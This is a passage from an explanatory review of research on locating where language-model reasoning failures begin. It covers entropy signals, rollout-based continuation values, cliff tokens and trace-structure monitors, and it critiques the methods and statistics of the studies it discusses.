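Zhu and colleagues also looked for a sign of the onset in the model's uncertainty. They used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over candidate tokens. For a segment, they averaged the entropy of its tokens:

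$$\bar{\mathcal{H}}(s_k) = \frac{1}{|s_k|} \sum_{t \in s_k} \mathcal{H}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $|s_k|$ is the number of tokens in the segment, and $\mathcal{H}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the entropy at one token. The average entropy rose sharply at the segment where the failure began. Invalid segments as a group also had higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001).

The spike cannot count as an early warning, because the average covers the whole segment that contains the error and is only available once that segment is finished. If the segment has 50 tokens and the false number is the thirtieth, the average includes 20 tokens that come after the mistake. The average also doesn't show whether the increase came from the tokens before the false number, the number itself or the text that follows it.

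To give warning, entropy would have to rise in the segment before the onset, or at least before the false token. Zhu and colleagues describe the spike as high relative to nearby segments, so entropy in the preceding segments was apparently fairly ordinary. The low p-value shows only that the group averages differ, not how well a monitor would perform at a fixed threshold. Zhu and colleagues' intervention, GUARD, instead uses the entropy of the first token in a new segment.

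### Was the mistake avoidable?

To find out whether the failures were inevitable, Zhu and colleagues returned to the last valid segment before each onset and sampled several new continuations. They called a failed trace recoverable if at least one continuation reached the correct answer. More than 20% of the failed traces were recoverable, so in those cases the model could still solve the problem after the last valid segment.

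This shows that the model could have avoided the mistake, but not that it could have recovered after making it. The new continuations start before the invalid segment, so the model never has to notice or repair it.

The percentage also depends on how many continuations the researchers sample. If each has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

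If each new attempt has a $p = 0.05$ chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of 32 will succeed 81% of the time. A trace can therefore count as recoverable even if almost every new attempt from it would fail.

In the remaining failures, up to 80% of them, no sampled continuation reached the answer even though the judge had found nothing wrong with the preceding segment. The problem may have been too difficult for a model of 1.5 billion parameters from the start. Or the valid steps may already have committed the model to an unproductive approach, as in the triangle example, in which case the failure began before the first invalid segment.

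### When the model corrects itself

Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of those for school problems, 32.2% for one set of olympiad problems and 51.8% for the hardest set. A monitor that stopped every response at its first error would therefore interrupt more than half of the responses in the hardest set that would have reached a correct answer.

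Yeadon and colleagues looked at why such errors did not lead to a wrong answer in their 24 cases. In eight, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested answer. Only two solutions had a serious flaw in the main argument and reached the right answer by luck.

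All 24 still count as flawed because annotators label the earliest false claim, whether or not the model later corrects it. The label also doesn't depend on which error caused a wrong answer. In one of the annotators' training examples, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. The correct label is step 2, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical result. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which mistake mattered most would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

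Ignoring later repairs is a sensible rule for checking an argument but a poor one for finding the onset of a failure, especially in long traces where models often reconsider. He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in their traces did not lead to the right answer. The rest did help, so a label that ignores repairs will sometimes mark an error the model had already corrected. These traces are also hard for people to follow. In a survey of nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks*, four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions in a trace with corrections and changes of direction.

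For a trace that ends in a wrong answer, a better definition of the onset is the earliest error that the model never corrects and that the wrong answer depends on. Suppose a model makes an error at step 3, corrects it at step 5, and makes an uncorrected error at step 8 that leads to the wrong answer. The failure begins at step 8, so an alarm at step 6 is two steps early. If the onset were defined as the first error, the same alarm would be three steps late.

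A reader of the whole trace can usually see whether the model corrected a mistake, but reading alone may not show whether a particular step caused the wrong answer. Researchers can test this by sampling continuations from just before and just after the step, then comparing how often each group reaches the correct answer.

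## When does a correct answer become unreachable?

Researchers can also use sampled continuations to define onset without judging whether a step is valid. Under this definition, a reasoning failure begins when the model has almost no chance left of reaching the correct answer. Subhnil and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems.

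A prefix is the problem together with everything the model has written up to a given step. The continuation value of a prefix is the probability that a continuation sampled from it ends in a correct answer:

$$V_t = P(Y = 1 \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix through step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning, so $V_0$ is the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt. Nobody can calculate these values exactly. Researchers estimate them by sampling $K$ fresh continuations, or rollouts, and taking the share that end correctly:

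$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y^{(j)}$$

A low value at one step doesn't settle the matter, because the model may notice its mistake later and correct it. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best value still to come along the trace:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The unrecoverable step is the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. An easier way to find it by hand is to locate the last step in the trace whose own value is above 0.1 and take the step after it.

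### The triangle solution again

The table below shows invented results from sampling 16 rollouts after each step of the ten-step triangle solution. The last column shows what would change if four rollouts from step 7 succeeded instead of none.

| Steps | Correct rollouts out of 16 | Estimated value | Best value still to come | Best value still to come if step 7 scores 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
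| 0 and 1 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original results, the unrecoverable step is step 4, where the solution adopts the area plan. The correct answer is unreachable from then on, although the first invalid step is still step 6.

In the version where step 7 scores 0.25, the unrecoverable step moves from 4 to 8, although the solution is unchanged. Perhaps a quarter of the continuations from step 7 rule out 2x + 8 = 0 because it would make a length negative, then start again with the Pythagorean theorem. An alarm at step 5 would be one step late with the original results and three steps early with the new ones.

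An older rule picks the first step with the lowest estimated value, which would be step 6 in both versions. In the data from Subhnil and colleagues, this rule picked the unrecoverable step in only 15.4% of the relevant traces for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model.

### Three types of failed trace

Failed traces fall into three types based on these values. Some are beyond the model from the start, because the value is never above 0.1, even at step 0. Others are lost partway, like the triangle solution. The rest are recoverable throughout, meaning rollouts from the last step tested still reached the correct answer more than 10% of the time.

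| Type of failed trace | Qwen3-4B (28,699 traces) | Qwen3-8B (24,871 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model from the start | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Lost partway | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Recoverable throughout | 5.2% | 8.6% |

More than half of the failures therefore have no point in the trace at which a correct answer became unreachable. A monitor could still usefully predict such a failure, but restarting the model from a few steps earlier would not help.

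A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts still counts as "beyond the model" here, although 100 samples would probably include a correct answer. Subhnil and colleagues also count any rollout with the right final answer as a success, even if its argument is bad.

Many of the traces that became unrecoverable partway never had a good chance of success. In about a third of those that Subhnil and colleagues used to test their probes (34% for the 4B model and 32% for the 8B model), the highest estimated value anywhere in the trace was 0.25 or less. Just before the unrecoverable step, the highest value still to come was also usually low. The triangle solution, which drops from 0.69 to 0.06 in one step, is an unusually clear case. In many real traces, only a small chance of success remained before the unrecoverable step, so a model sent back to the step before it would still fail most of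 the time.

### How much depends on the sampling?

Subhnil and colleagues used steps of at least 400 tokens. They sampled eight rollouts at steps 0, 1 and 2 and at every second step after that, then resampled some of these steps with 16 rollouts.

With eight rollouts, a single success gives a value of 0.125, which is enough for a step to count as recoverable. If the true chance of success is 5%, at least one of the eight will succeed about 34% of the time. Because the definition uses the best later value, one lucky rollout near the end of a trace moves the unrecoverable step past that point, while an unlucky result earlier usually changes nothing. Sampling noise therefore tends to make the unrecoverable step appear later than it is. Using 16 rollouts reduces this problem because at least two must succeed. More than 70% of the unrecoverable steps had 16 rollouts.

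A smaller set of 4B traces shows the effect of sampling less. It used four rollouts per step, and eight at the steps chosen for rechecking. Of the 815 traces classified as lost partway in this set, 76 were classified in the main data as beyond the model from the start and eight as recoverable. A few lucky rollouts would explain most of these differences.

The threshold matters less, at least over a small range. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.10 changed the shares of the three types by less than two percentage points. The only result between those thresholds is one success in 16. At 0.15, one success in eight no longer counts as recoverable, so some traces move from the lost-partway group to the group beyond the model.

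The length limit on rollouts may matter more. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens of reasoning, rollouts from the start would hit the limit and presumably count as failures. A trace that went wrong early on such a problem might then never show a value above 0.1, so it would look hopeless from the start. The lost-partway group would therefore contain mainly late losses. Subhnil and colleagues list token limits among the choices that affect their three types, but they give no results for a longer limit.

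### The look-ahead problem

The definition depends on the rest of the trace, which a monitor running alongside the model doesn't yet have. After step 6 of the triangle solution, for example, the model might carry on with the algebra. If no later value rises above 0.1, the unrecoverable step is 4. Or the model might remark at step 7 that the length seems to be negative, which raises the value to 0.25, but then dismiss the remark and give the wrong answer anyway. In that case, the unrecoverable step is 8. A monitor at step 6 has the same text in both cases, so it can't tell which step is the unrecoverable one.

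Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 2. Whatever its labels or training method, a rule that reads only the prefix can give the exact best value still to come only if that value is the same in every failed continuation of the prefix. The same holds for the position of the unrecoverable step. Reading hidden states doesn't remove this limit, because the model computes them from the prefix.

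The result is limited because a monitor can still estimate the average of the best value still to come. Subhnil and colleagues also did not measure how much that value varies between continuations, so the proposition describes a possible obstacle but not its size. An uncertain answer doesn't prove that the obstacle exists. If the value stayed at 0.5 in every continuation until the final answer, the outcome would be a coin toss, but the best value still to come would not vary.

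A monitor that knew only the current value could already do quite well. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to choose each one. So a low value can't often be followed by a high one. If the current value is $V_t$, the chance that the value ever reaches a level $a$ later on is at most

$$\frac{V_t}{a}$$

If the current value is 0.01, at most 10% of continuations can ever get back to 0.1. An alarm at that point would seldom be premature, even though nobody could yet identify the unrecoverable step. At a current value of 0.06, the limit is 60%, so the trace may well become recoverable again. It is hard to estimate the current value well without sampling many rollouts at every step.

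Once the trace is finished, look-ahead is no longer a problem, but the rollouts still take compute. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that first tests every second step and then narrows the interval. It came within two steps of the labelled unrecoverable step in 80% of cases and needed rollouts at an average of 6.6 points per trace. But the search used the same rollouts as the labels, so the 80% figure doesn't show how well it would do with fresh rollouts.

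### Early errors, late losses

In traces where the correct answer became unreachable partway through, the median point at which this happened was 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Zhu and colleagues, who identified onsets by judging validity, found most of them in the first 30%. These results are compatible, but the difference in timing needs an explanation.

Much of the difference between the studies may come from which traces each one counted. The late medians exclude traces on problems that the model could not solve from the start. Under the same definition, those traces are lost at step 0. Adding them back makes them 59% of all lost traces for the 4B model and 58% for the 8B model, so the median falls from 70% or 75% to zero. Zhu and colleagues did not filter their failures this way, so they may have counted many failures on problems that the model could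 not solve from the start.

The definitions also measure different things. An invalid step can come early and leave the model time to correct it, while the unrecoverable step ends the last stretch from which the model could still recover. Other work that uses rollouts also finds late differences. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025), whose models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-Math-7B-Instruct, sampled 32 continuations at every token of a correct and an incorrect trace for each question. The success rates were similar early on and separated in the later steps. But the experiment included only questions with a correct trace, so it also leaves out problems that the model never solves. It therefore can't show whether the late positions come from the definition or from the choice of problems.

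Model size could explain some of the gap. Zhu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and larger models may be better at correcting themselves, which would keep their traces recoverable for longer. The later median for the 8B model fits this idea but supports it only weakly, because the two Qwen3 models failed on different traces.

Step length is the least convincing explanation. In an 8,000-token trace, a 400-token step is 5% of the trace. Testing only every second step could shift the measured position by about 10% of the trace, which is too little to move it from the first third to the last third.

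A direct test would apply both definitions to the same traces, which neither study did. If a trace had an invalid step 20% of the way through and an unrecoverable step at 70%, an alarm anywhere in the half of the trace between them would come after the error but still early enough to recover the correct answer.

### How much does a wrong first step cost?

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that many failures of reasoning models begin in the first step. They divide the reasoning into steps at each "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach, so the first step can be an entire attempt at the problem. In one of their datasets, first steps average 1,355 tokens, more than three times the minimum step length that Subhnil and colleagues use.

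The researchers judged the first step of a reasoning trace by stopping the model at the end of that step and making it answer immediately. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 38 competition questions that it got right in some of its 64 attempts and wrong in others. When the immediate answer was wrong, accuracy at the end of the full trace was 40% lower on average. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. This is a correlation, and a wrong immediate answer doesn't prove that the first step contains an error, because the model may not have finished the calculation.

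They also planted errors. They took the closing summary of a correct trace, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The altered summary then became the first step of a new trace. The 7B model's accuracy was 94.8% with the unaltered summary and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of an ordinary mistake, because the unaltered summary nearly gives the model the solution.

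A third experiment uses a fairer baseline, comparing accuracy after a wrong first step with accuracy on the question alone. Liao and colleagues built the LaBoR benchmark from 53 competition questions, each with a flawed first step written by the 7B model. They kept a first step only if it led to a wrong immediate answer and neither the 7B model nor its 14B relative recovered when continuing from it. They then inserted these steps into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, as if each model had written them itself.

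Most of the models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six questions out of 53. The strongest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and lost nothing, although two smaller models had failed to recover from the same first steps. A wrong first step usually lowers the continuation value, but on average it is far from unrecoverable, and its effect depends on which model continues.

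LaBoR is small, and the filter tends to select questions that the tested models would often get wrong anyway, so their accuracy has less room to fall. The researchers inferred from wrong answers that the first steps were flawed, and they marked the errors in only two of those steps.

### Can a single token ruin a trace?

Measurements taken hundreds of tokens apart, or averaged over many traces, can't show how suddenly the chance of reaching a correct answer falls. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* measured recovery on 131 questions by sampling 32 continuations from points every 10% of the way through a wrong response, from 10% to 90%. The average it reports would decline gradually even if each response had a single sharp drop in a different place.

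Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, sampled 64 rollouts after every token. They used seven Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. A cliff token is one at which the estimated value drops by more than a set margin:

$$\hat{p}_{t-1} - \hat{p}_t > 0.1 + 1.645 \cdot \text{SE}_t$$

Here $t$ counts tokens instead of steps, and $\text{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, or how much that difference would vary by chance. The margin is largest when the values are near 0.5, where rollouts are least consistent. Suppose the value falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is about 0.083, so the margin is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083, about 0.24. The drop of 0.35 is larger than the margin, so the token is a cliff.

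In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the different prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. It wrote 2 × 2 × 7 and then a second 7 where the 3 belonged, and its chance of success collapsed at that digit. Its final answer was 22 instead of 25. The drop came at the error in this trace, but drops can also come at other tokens. In a Qwen3-4B trace, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, and neither token was the miscalculated number, 443. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and reached the right answer. By then its chance of success had climbed to 0.80.

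To test whether cliffs matter, Ko and colleagues took traces that ended in wrong answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. On school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of single attempts started before the cliff and 23% of those started after it. These rollouts were separate from the ones used to locate the cliffs, so chance variation in the original rollouts can't explain the difference.

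A correct answer is usually still reachable after a cliff. With 64 attempts from just after the cliff, the models found a correct answer in 86% of the traces, averaged over the different settings. Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 32.4% ended in a correct answer. When a problem is beyond the model's ability, the trace has no cliffs because its estimated value is too low from the start to drop sharply. In 30 failed attempts at competition problems, the smallest Llama model's estimated value stayed below 0.05 throughout.

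Some of the cliffs are probably not real. For Qwen3-8B, 48% of them occurred at tokens the model had given a probability above 99%. The value before a token is the average over all possible choices, so choosing a token with a probability above 99% can't lower the true value by more than one percentage point, but a cliff requires a drop of at least 18 points. Unless restarting the text somehow changed the model's probabilities, these cliffs must come mostly from noise in the rollouts. The margin limits false positives for each token, but it isn't adjusted for testing every token in a trace.

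The problem is smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where 22% of cliffs are of this kind and 53% occurred when the sampling software picked a token other than the model's most likely one, which can be a genuine accident of sampling. Ko and colleagues also found that training models to avoid the near-certain cliff tokens helped less than training them to avoid the others. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing such a high-probability choice, but false cliffs would produce the same result. False cliffs would also inflate the share of traces that seemed to recover (32.4%), since some of those traces may never have hit a real cliff.

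Finding cliffs this way took 4,047 A100 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces, or about two and a half GPU-hours per trace. That is practical for research but far too slow for a monitor.

### Why the value can fall suddenly

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, offer a mathematical explanation for such drops. They treat a model's possible responses as a mixture of groups, such as correct and wrong answers to the same problem. In their basic experiment, they cut off the end of a finished response and have the model write a new ending. If they remove only the last few words of a story about a cat, the new version will still be about a cat, but if they cut before the cat first appears, it may be about a dog. A critical window is the stretch of text over which moving the cut makes this difference.

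For correct and wrong answers, the core of the argument is Bayes' rule:

$$V(s) = \frac{w \, p_R(s)}{w \, p_R(s) + (1-w) \, p_W(s)}$$

Here $w$ is the model's chance of success before it writes anything, $p_R(s)$ is the share of its correct responses that begin with the prefix $s$, and $p_W(s)$ is the share of its wrong responses that do. While a prefix is about equally common in both groups, a new ending is about as likely to be correct as a fresh attempt. Once the prefix is much more common among wrong responses, almost every new ending will be wrong. The value starts to fall where the prefix becomes less common among correct responses than among wrong ones.

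In the triangle solution, the starting value is 0.75, so correct answers outnumber wrong ones by three to one. After step 3, the value is 0.69, which means the opening through step 3 is about 1.4 times as common among wrong responses as among correct ones. The critical window is at step 4, where the value falls to 0.06 and wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 15 to one. The opening through step 4 must therefore be 45 times as common among wrong responses as among correct ones.

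The theory requires no particular assumption about how responses are distributed, and it applies to image generators as well as language models. The length of a window depends on how quickly the two groups of responses become distinguishable, so the theory doesn't guarantee that every window is short. If the groups diverge over many paragraphs, the value will fall gradually, as it seems to in many of the traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied.

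Li, Karan and Chen also looked for critical windows in responses from three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The windows often coincided with important mistakes, but the argument doesn't require a mistake. A true statement lowers the value as much as a false one if both are equally rare in the model's correct solutions and equally common in its wrong ones. So step 4 of the triangle solution can be the unrecoverable step even though it contains nothing false.

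## Do token probabilities and the visible text warn of a failure?

A monitor can look for signs of failure in the probabilities that the model already computes for each next token, and in the text so far. Sampling dozens of continuations after every token to see whether the chance of a correct answer has fallen would take too much computation. Neither the probabilities nor the text requires access to hidden states, so some commercial models can be monitored this way too. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, they could get the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no probabilities from Claude models.

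### Entropy and divergence

The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of candidate token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Divergence measures how much the probabilities change from one position to the next. A common version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, takes the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtracts the average of the two entropies:

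$$D_t = H\left(\frac{p_{t-1} + p_t}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_{t-1}) + H(p_t)}{2}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 nats, when they share no candidates.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens, "plus" and "minus". The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one position, and 0.5 and 0.5 at the next. The averaged probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, have an entropy of 0.61. The entropies at the two positions are 0.33 and 0.69, which average 0.51. The divergence is the difference between 0.61 and 0.51, which is 0.10. The table adds two other possibilities for the second position.

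| Probabilities before (plus, minus) | Probabilities now (plus, minus) | Entropy now | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the model gives "minus" as high a probability as it gave "plus" a moment earlier. This reversal shows up in the divergence between the two distributions but not in the entropy.

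In real text, divergence is harder to interpret because the likely kind of word changes from one position to the next. After "the", the likely tokens are nouns and adjectives, and after the noun they are mostly verbs, so the probabilities change almost completely even when the reasoning is fine.

### Why uncertainty rises at a fork

Most tokens in a reasoning trace are easy to predict. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the least uncertain 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, while a few transition words contributed most of it. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common among the most uncertain 5% of tokens in each trace. These uncertain tokens may mark points where the reasoning could go in several directions.

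Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested whether a single token can change how a response ends. In one of their examples, a model writes the current year before naming the British head of state. It will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it writes 2021 and King Charles if it writes 2024. They took GPT-3.5's responses on seven tasks, replaced tokens one at a time with other likely candidates and sampled new endings. For one HotpotQA question, which required combining several facts, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where it switched abruptly to the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

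After a fork like this, the remaining tokens can be almost certain because they follow from the choice the model has already made. A monitor that measures uncertainty at the final answer would therefore miss the fork. Uncertainty at the fork itself can be measured before the choice is made, because the model computes its probabilities before the software picks a token.

The entropy is the same whichever token the software picks. If 2021 and 2024 each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats in both the response that goes on to the right answer and the one that goes wrong. High entropy at that point means the model could produce either year, so an alarm based on it would interrupt both responses.

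Many high-entropy tokens aren't forks. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities when the choice has no effect on the answer. But Bigelow and colleagues found forks at unlikely places, such as punctuation marks and the choice between "that" and "who". *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns against interpreting the level of entropy on its own. High entropy can come from useful exploration or from confusion, and low entropy from a sound conclusion or from settling on a wrong path too soon. So the entropy spike that Zhu and colleagues found in segments where failures began doesn't prove that a similar spike elsewhere signals a failure.

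### Errors without hesitation

A model that has learned a common misconception can give the wrong answer a probability of 0.98. If one other token gets the remaining probability, the entropy is about 0.1 nats. A correct answer with the same probability would give the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

How often this matters depends on the questions. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2, a much larger model than most studied in this field, on 12,032 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model's average entropy was 1.57 nats when its answer was wrong and 0.84 when it was right, so wrong answers do tend to come with more uncertainty on a broad set of questions.

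The difference nearly disappears on questions that invite confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions that depend on a definition the model had not been given. Disagreement among ten samples and the model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.62. All of these scores use complete answers, so a monitor that had to decide partway through an answer would have less information.

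The same token probability can also correspond to different levels of accuracy at different points in a trace. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the gap between the confidence implied by the token probabilities and the actual accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. A fixed probability threshold that works near the start may therefore work badly later.

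Confident errors are hard to spot in the wording too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple model that runs on the user's device. A classifier given only features a user can see distinguished confident wrong answers from confident right ones with an AUROC of 0.55, which is equivalent to chance. Response length scored 0.68 on reasoning tasks but only 0.51 on factual questions. Length is a useful baseline for more elaborate signals, but a monitor that runs while the model is responding can't use it in full because only the length so far is available.

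### Can the peak of a signal serve as a warning?

Entropy and divergence can be combined into one instability score at each token, and the highest score in the trace then gives a single number for the whole response:

$$I_t = D_t + H_t, \qquad S = \max_t I_t$$

Researchers tested this peak on six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Responses with higher peaks were more often wrong, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on 1,319 school mathematics problems and 0.57 to 0.68 on 7,405 HotpotQA questions.

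Nearly all of the combined score's predictive power came from entropy. On 300 of the mathematics problems, the peak entropy of Llama-3.2-1B alone had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.657 for the combined score. Peak divergence alone had an AUROC of 0.511, which is close to chance, as one would expect if divergence is high almost everywhere in ordinary text.

The peak score is known only when the response ends, but a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as a token's score exceeds a threshold. This flags the same responses as checking the peak against that threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2.0 and the score first exceeds it at token 40, with 2.1, then peaks at 2.6 at token 90, the alarm comes at token 40. The peak's AUROC doesn't show whether the alarm comes before or after the failure begins.

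The researchers came closer to testing a warning when they took the peak over only the first 50 tokens. This limit also removes an advantage of the full peak, since longer responses have more chances to reach a high score. On the mathematics problems, the AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.65, which is modest but better than chance, so the first 50 tokens contain some information about the outcome. That information may still come after the error, because nobody labelled where the failures began.

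Much of the signal seems to come from how uncertain a response is overall. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each of Llama-3.2-1B's responses, the peak over the first 50 positions still had an AUROC of 0.617, against 0.664 in the true order. A hard question could make the whole response uncertain even if no particular step went wrong.

The position of the peak also mattered. In 100 responses from the same model, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter and 14% when it came in the second half, though the late group had only 14 responses, two of them correct. An early burst of uncertainty may leave the model time to settle on a good approach. Position was measured as a share of the response's full length, which a monitor can't calculate until the response ends. When the researchers compared positions within the first 50 tokens instead, accuracy was again lower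 for later peaks, at 28% against 54% for the earliest.

This pattern complicates early warning because the alarms that would leave the most time to act are also the most likely to interrupt a response that would have recovered.

The signal can even be reversed. Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered only about eight of 300 logical reasoning questions from the ReClor benchmark, and the signal tended to peak higher in those responses than in the wrong ones. Most of the model's errors were steady and confident. A monitor with the usual threshold would have failed here, though eight correct responses are too few to say much about logical reasoning in general.

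### The most informative prefix is not an onset

In some settings, as Thoria and colleagues found, token probabilities predict a wrong answer best at an early commitment point, and more text makes the prediction worse. To find that point, they used entropy and four related quantities, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. They took the average and the maximum of each over the first $T$ tokens of a trace and trained a simple classifier on the ten resulting numbers. They then compared each prefix length with the full trace:

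$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(T) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full})$$

PR-AUC summarises what share of a classifier's alarms are correct as it catches more of the failures. Its chance level is the share of responses that fail, rather than 0.5.

The pattern is called committed failure if some prefix gives a higher PR-AUC than the full trace. For Gemma4-31B on programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens but 0.37 with the full trace. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, persistent uncertainty, on competition mathematics, where PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full trace. *ERR+* (2026) describes something similar in reasoning models, where entropy averaged over the trace so far fell sharply after an exploratory phase in correct traces but stayed high in incorrect ones.

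Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 settings, mostly pairs of a model and a benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 14 of the 20 are committed failures, for which the prediction is that $\Delta$ is positive at the commitment point. Settings are placed in that group because their $\Delta$ is positive, so the prediction could hardly have failed for them. The other nine settings have persistent uncertainty, and the prediction is that no prefix beats the full trace. This held in six of them, and in the other three a prefix beat the full trace by a small margin.

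Thoria and colleagues also chose the best of several prefix lengths using the same responses they used to measure the gain, so it will often beat the full trace by luck. In most of the 14 committed settings, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero, and the pooled gain is only 0.013. A few settings, such as Gemma4-31B on programming problems, give clearer evidence that later text can make the prediction worse.

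Even there, the commitment point is not necessarily where any response went wrong. If half of a model's failures began at token 100 and half at token 900, a classifier might do best when given the first 512 tokens, although no failure began near token 512.

Averaging can also make a particular prefix length predict failure best. Suppose a trace has an entropy of 0.2 nats at every token except for 50 uncertain ones near the start, where it is 1.0. The average is 0.36 over the first 256 tokens but 0.22 over the first 2,048, which is barely above the background. This dilution alone could make the prediction worse as the prefix grows, whether or not the model had committed to anything. The maximum isn't diluted, but a later, irrelevant peak can replace it.

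*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* tracks the model's uncertainty about its final answer from step to step rather than using an average. Accepting only traces in which that uncertainty kept falling raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and kept 73.7% of the questions. Using the entropy at the last step instead raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But Thoria and colleagues found that the level of token entropy predicted failure better than the shape of its curve. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can be uncertain about its next word but confident in its final answer.

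Comparing whole responses detects failures much better than measuring the uncertainty within one. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the share of 15 responses that agreed with each other had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the token probabilities of a single response. Adding the token probabilities to the agreement score raised its PR-AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, but the intervals for these gains include zero. Measuring agreement this way requires 15 finished responses, so it can't warn of a failure while the first is being written.

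### Reading how the reasoning is organised

A monitor can also track the function of each sentence rather than whether it is true. Sourav and Balwani (2026) did this in *The Tell-Tale Trace* with Boolean satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. The model must decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. For example, setting B to true satisfies both "A or B" and "not A or B", but no assignment satisfies both "A" and "not A". A separate program, called a solver, determined whether each problem was satisfiable and, if it was, also checked the model's assignment against every clause.

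The models were Qwen3-8B and 14B, Llama3-8B and 70B, and OLMo2-13B. Since one difficulty level would be too easy for some and too hard for others, Sourav and Balwani chose levels at which each model was right 30% to 90% of the time. They then used simple text-matching rules to give each sentence a role, such as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking or announcing the answer. From the sequence of roles, they computed how much of the trace each role took up, how often the model returned to a recent pattern and how varied its transitions between roles were.

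On satisfiable problems that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right, Llama's traces were shorter, averaging 40 sentences to Qwen's 60, and contained more checking and repetition. Statements of the answer began 77% of the way through Llama's traces, compared with 90% for Qwen's. Sourav and Balwani call this premature verification collapse.

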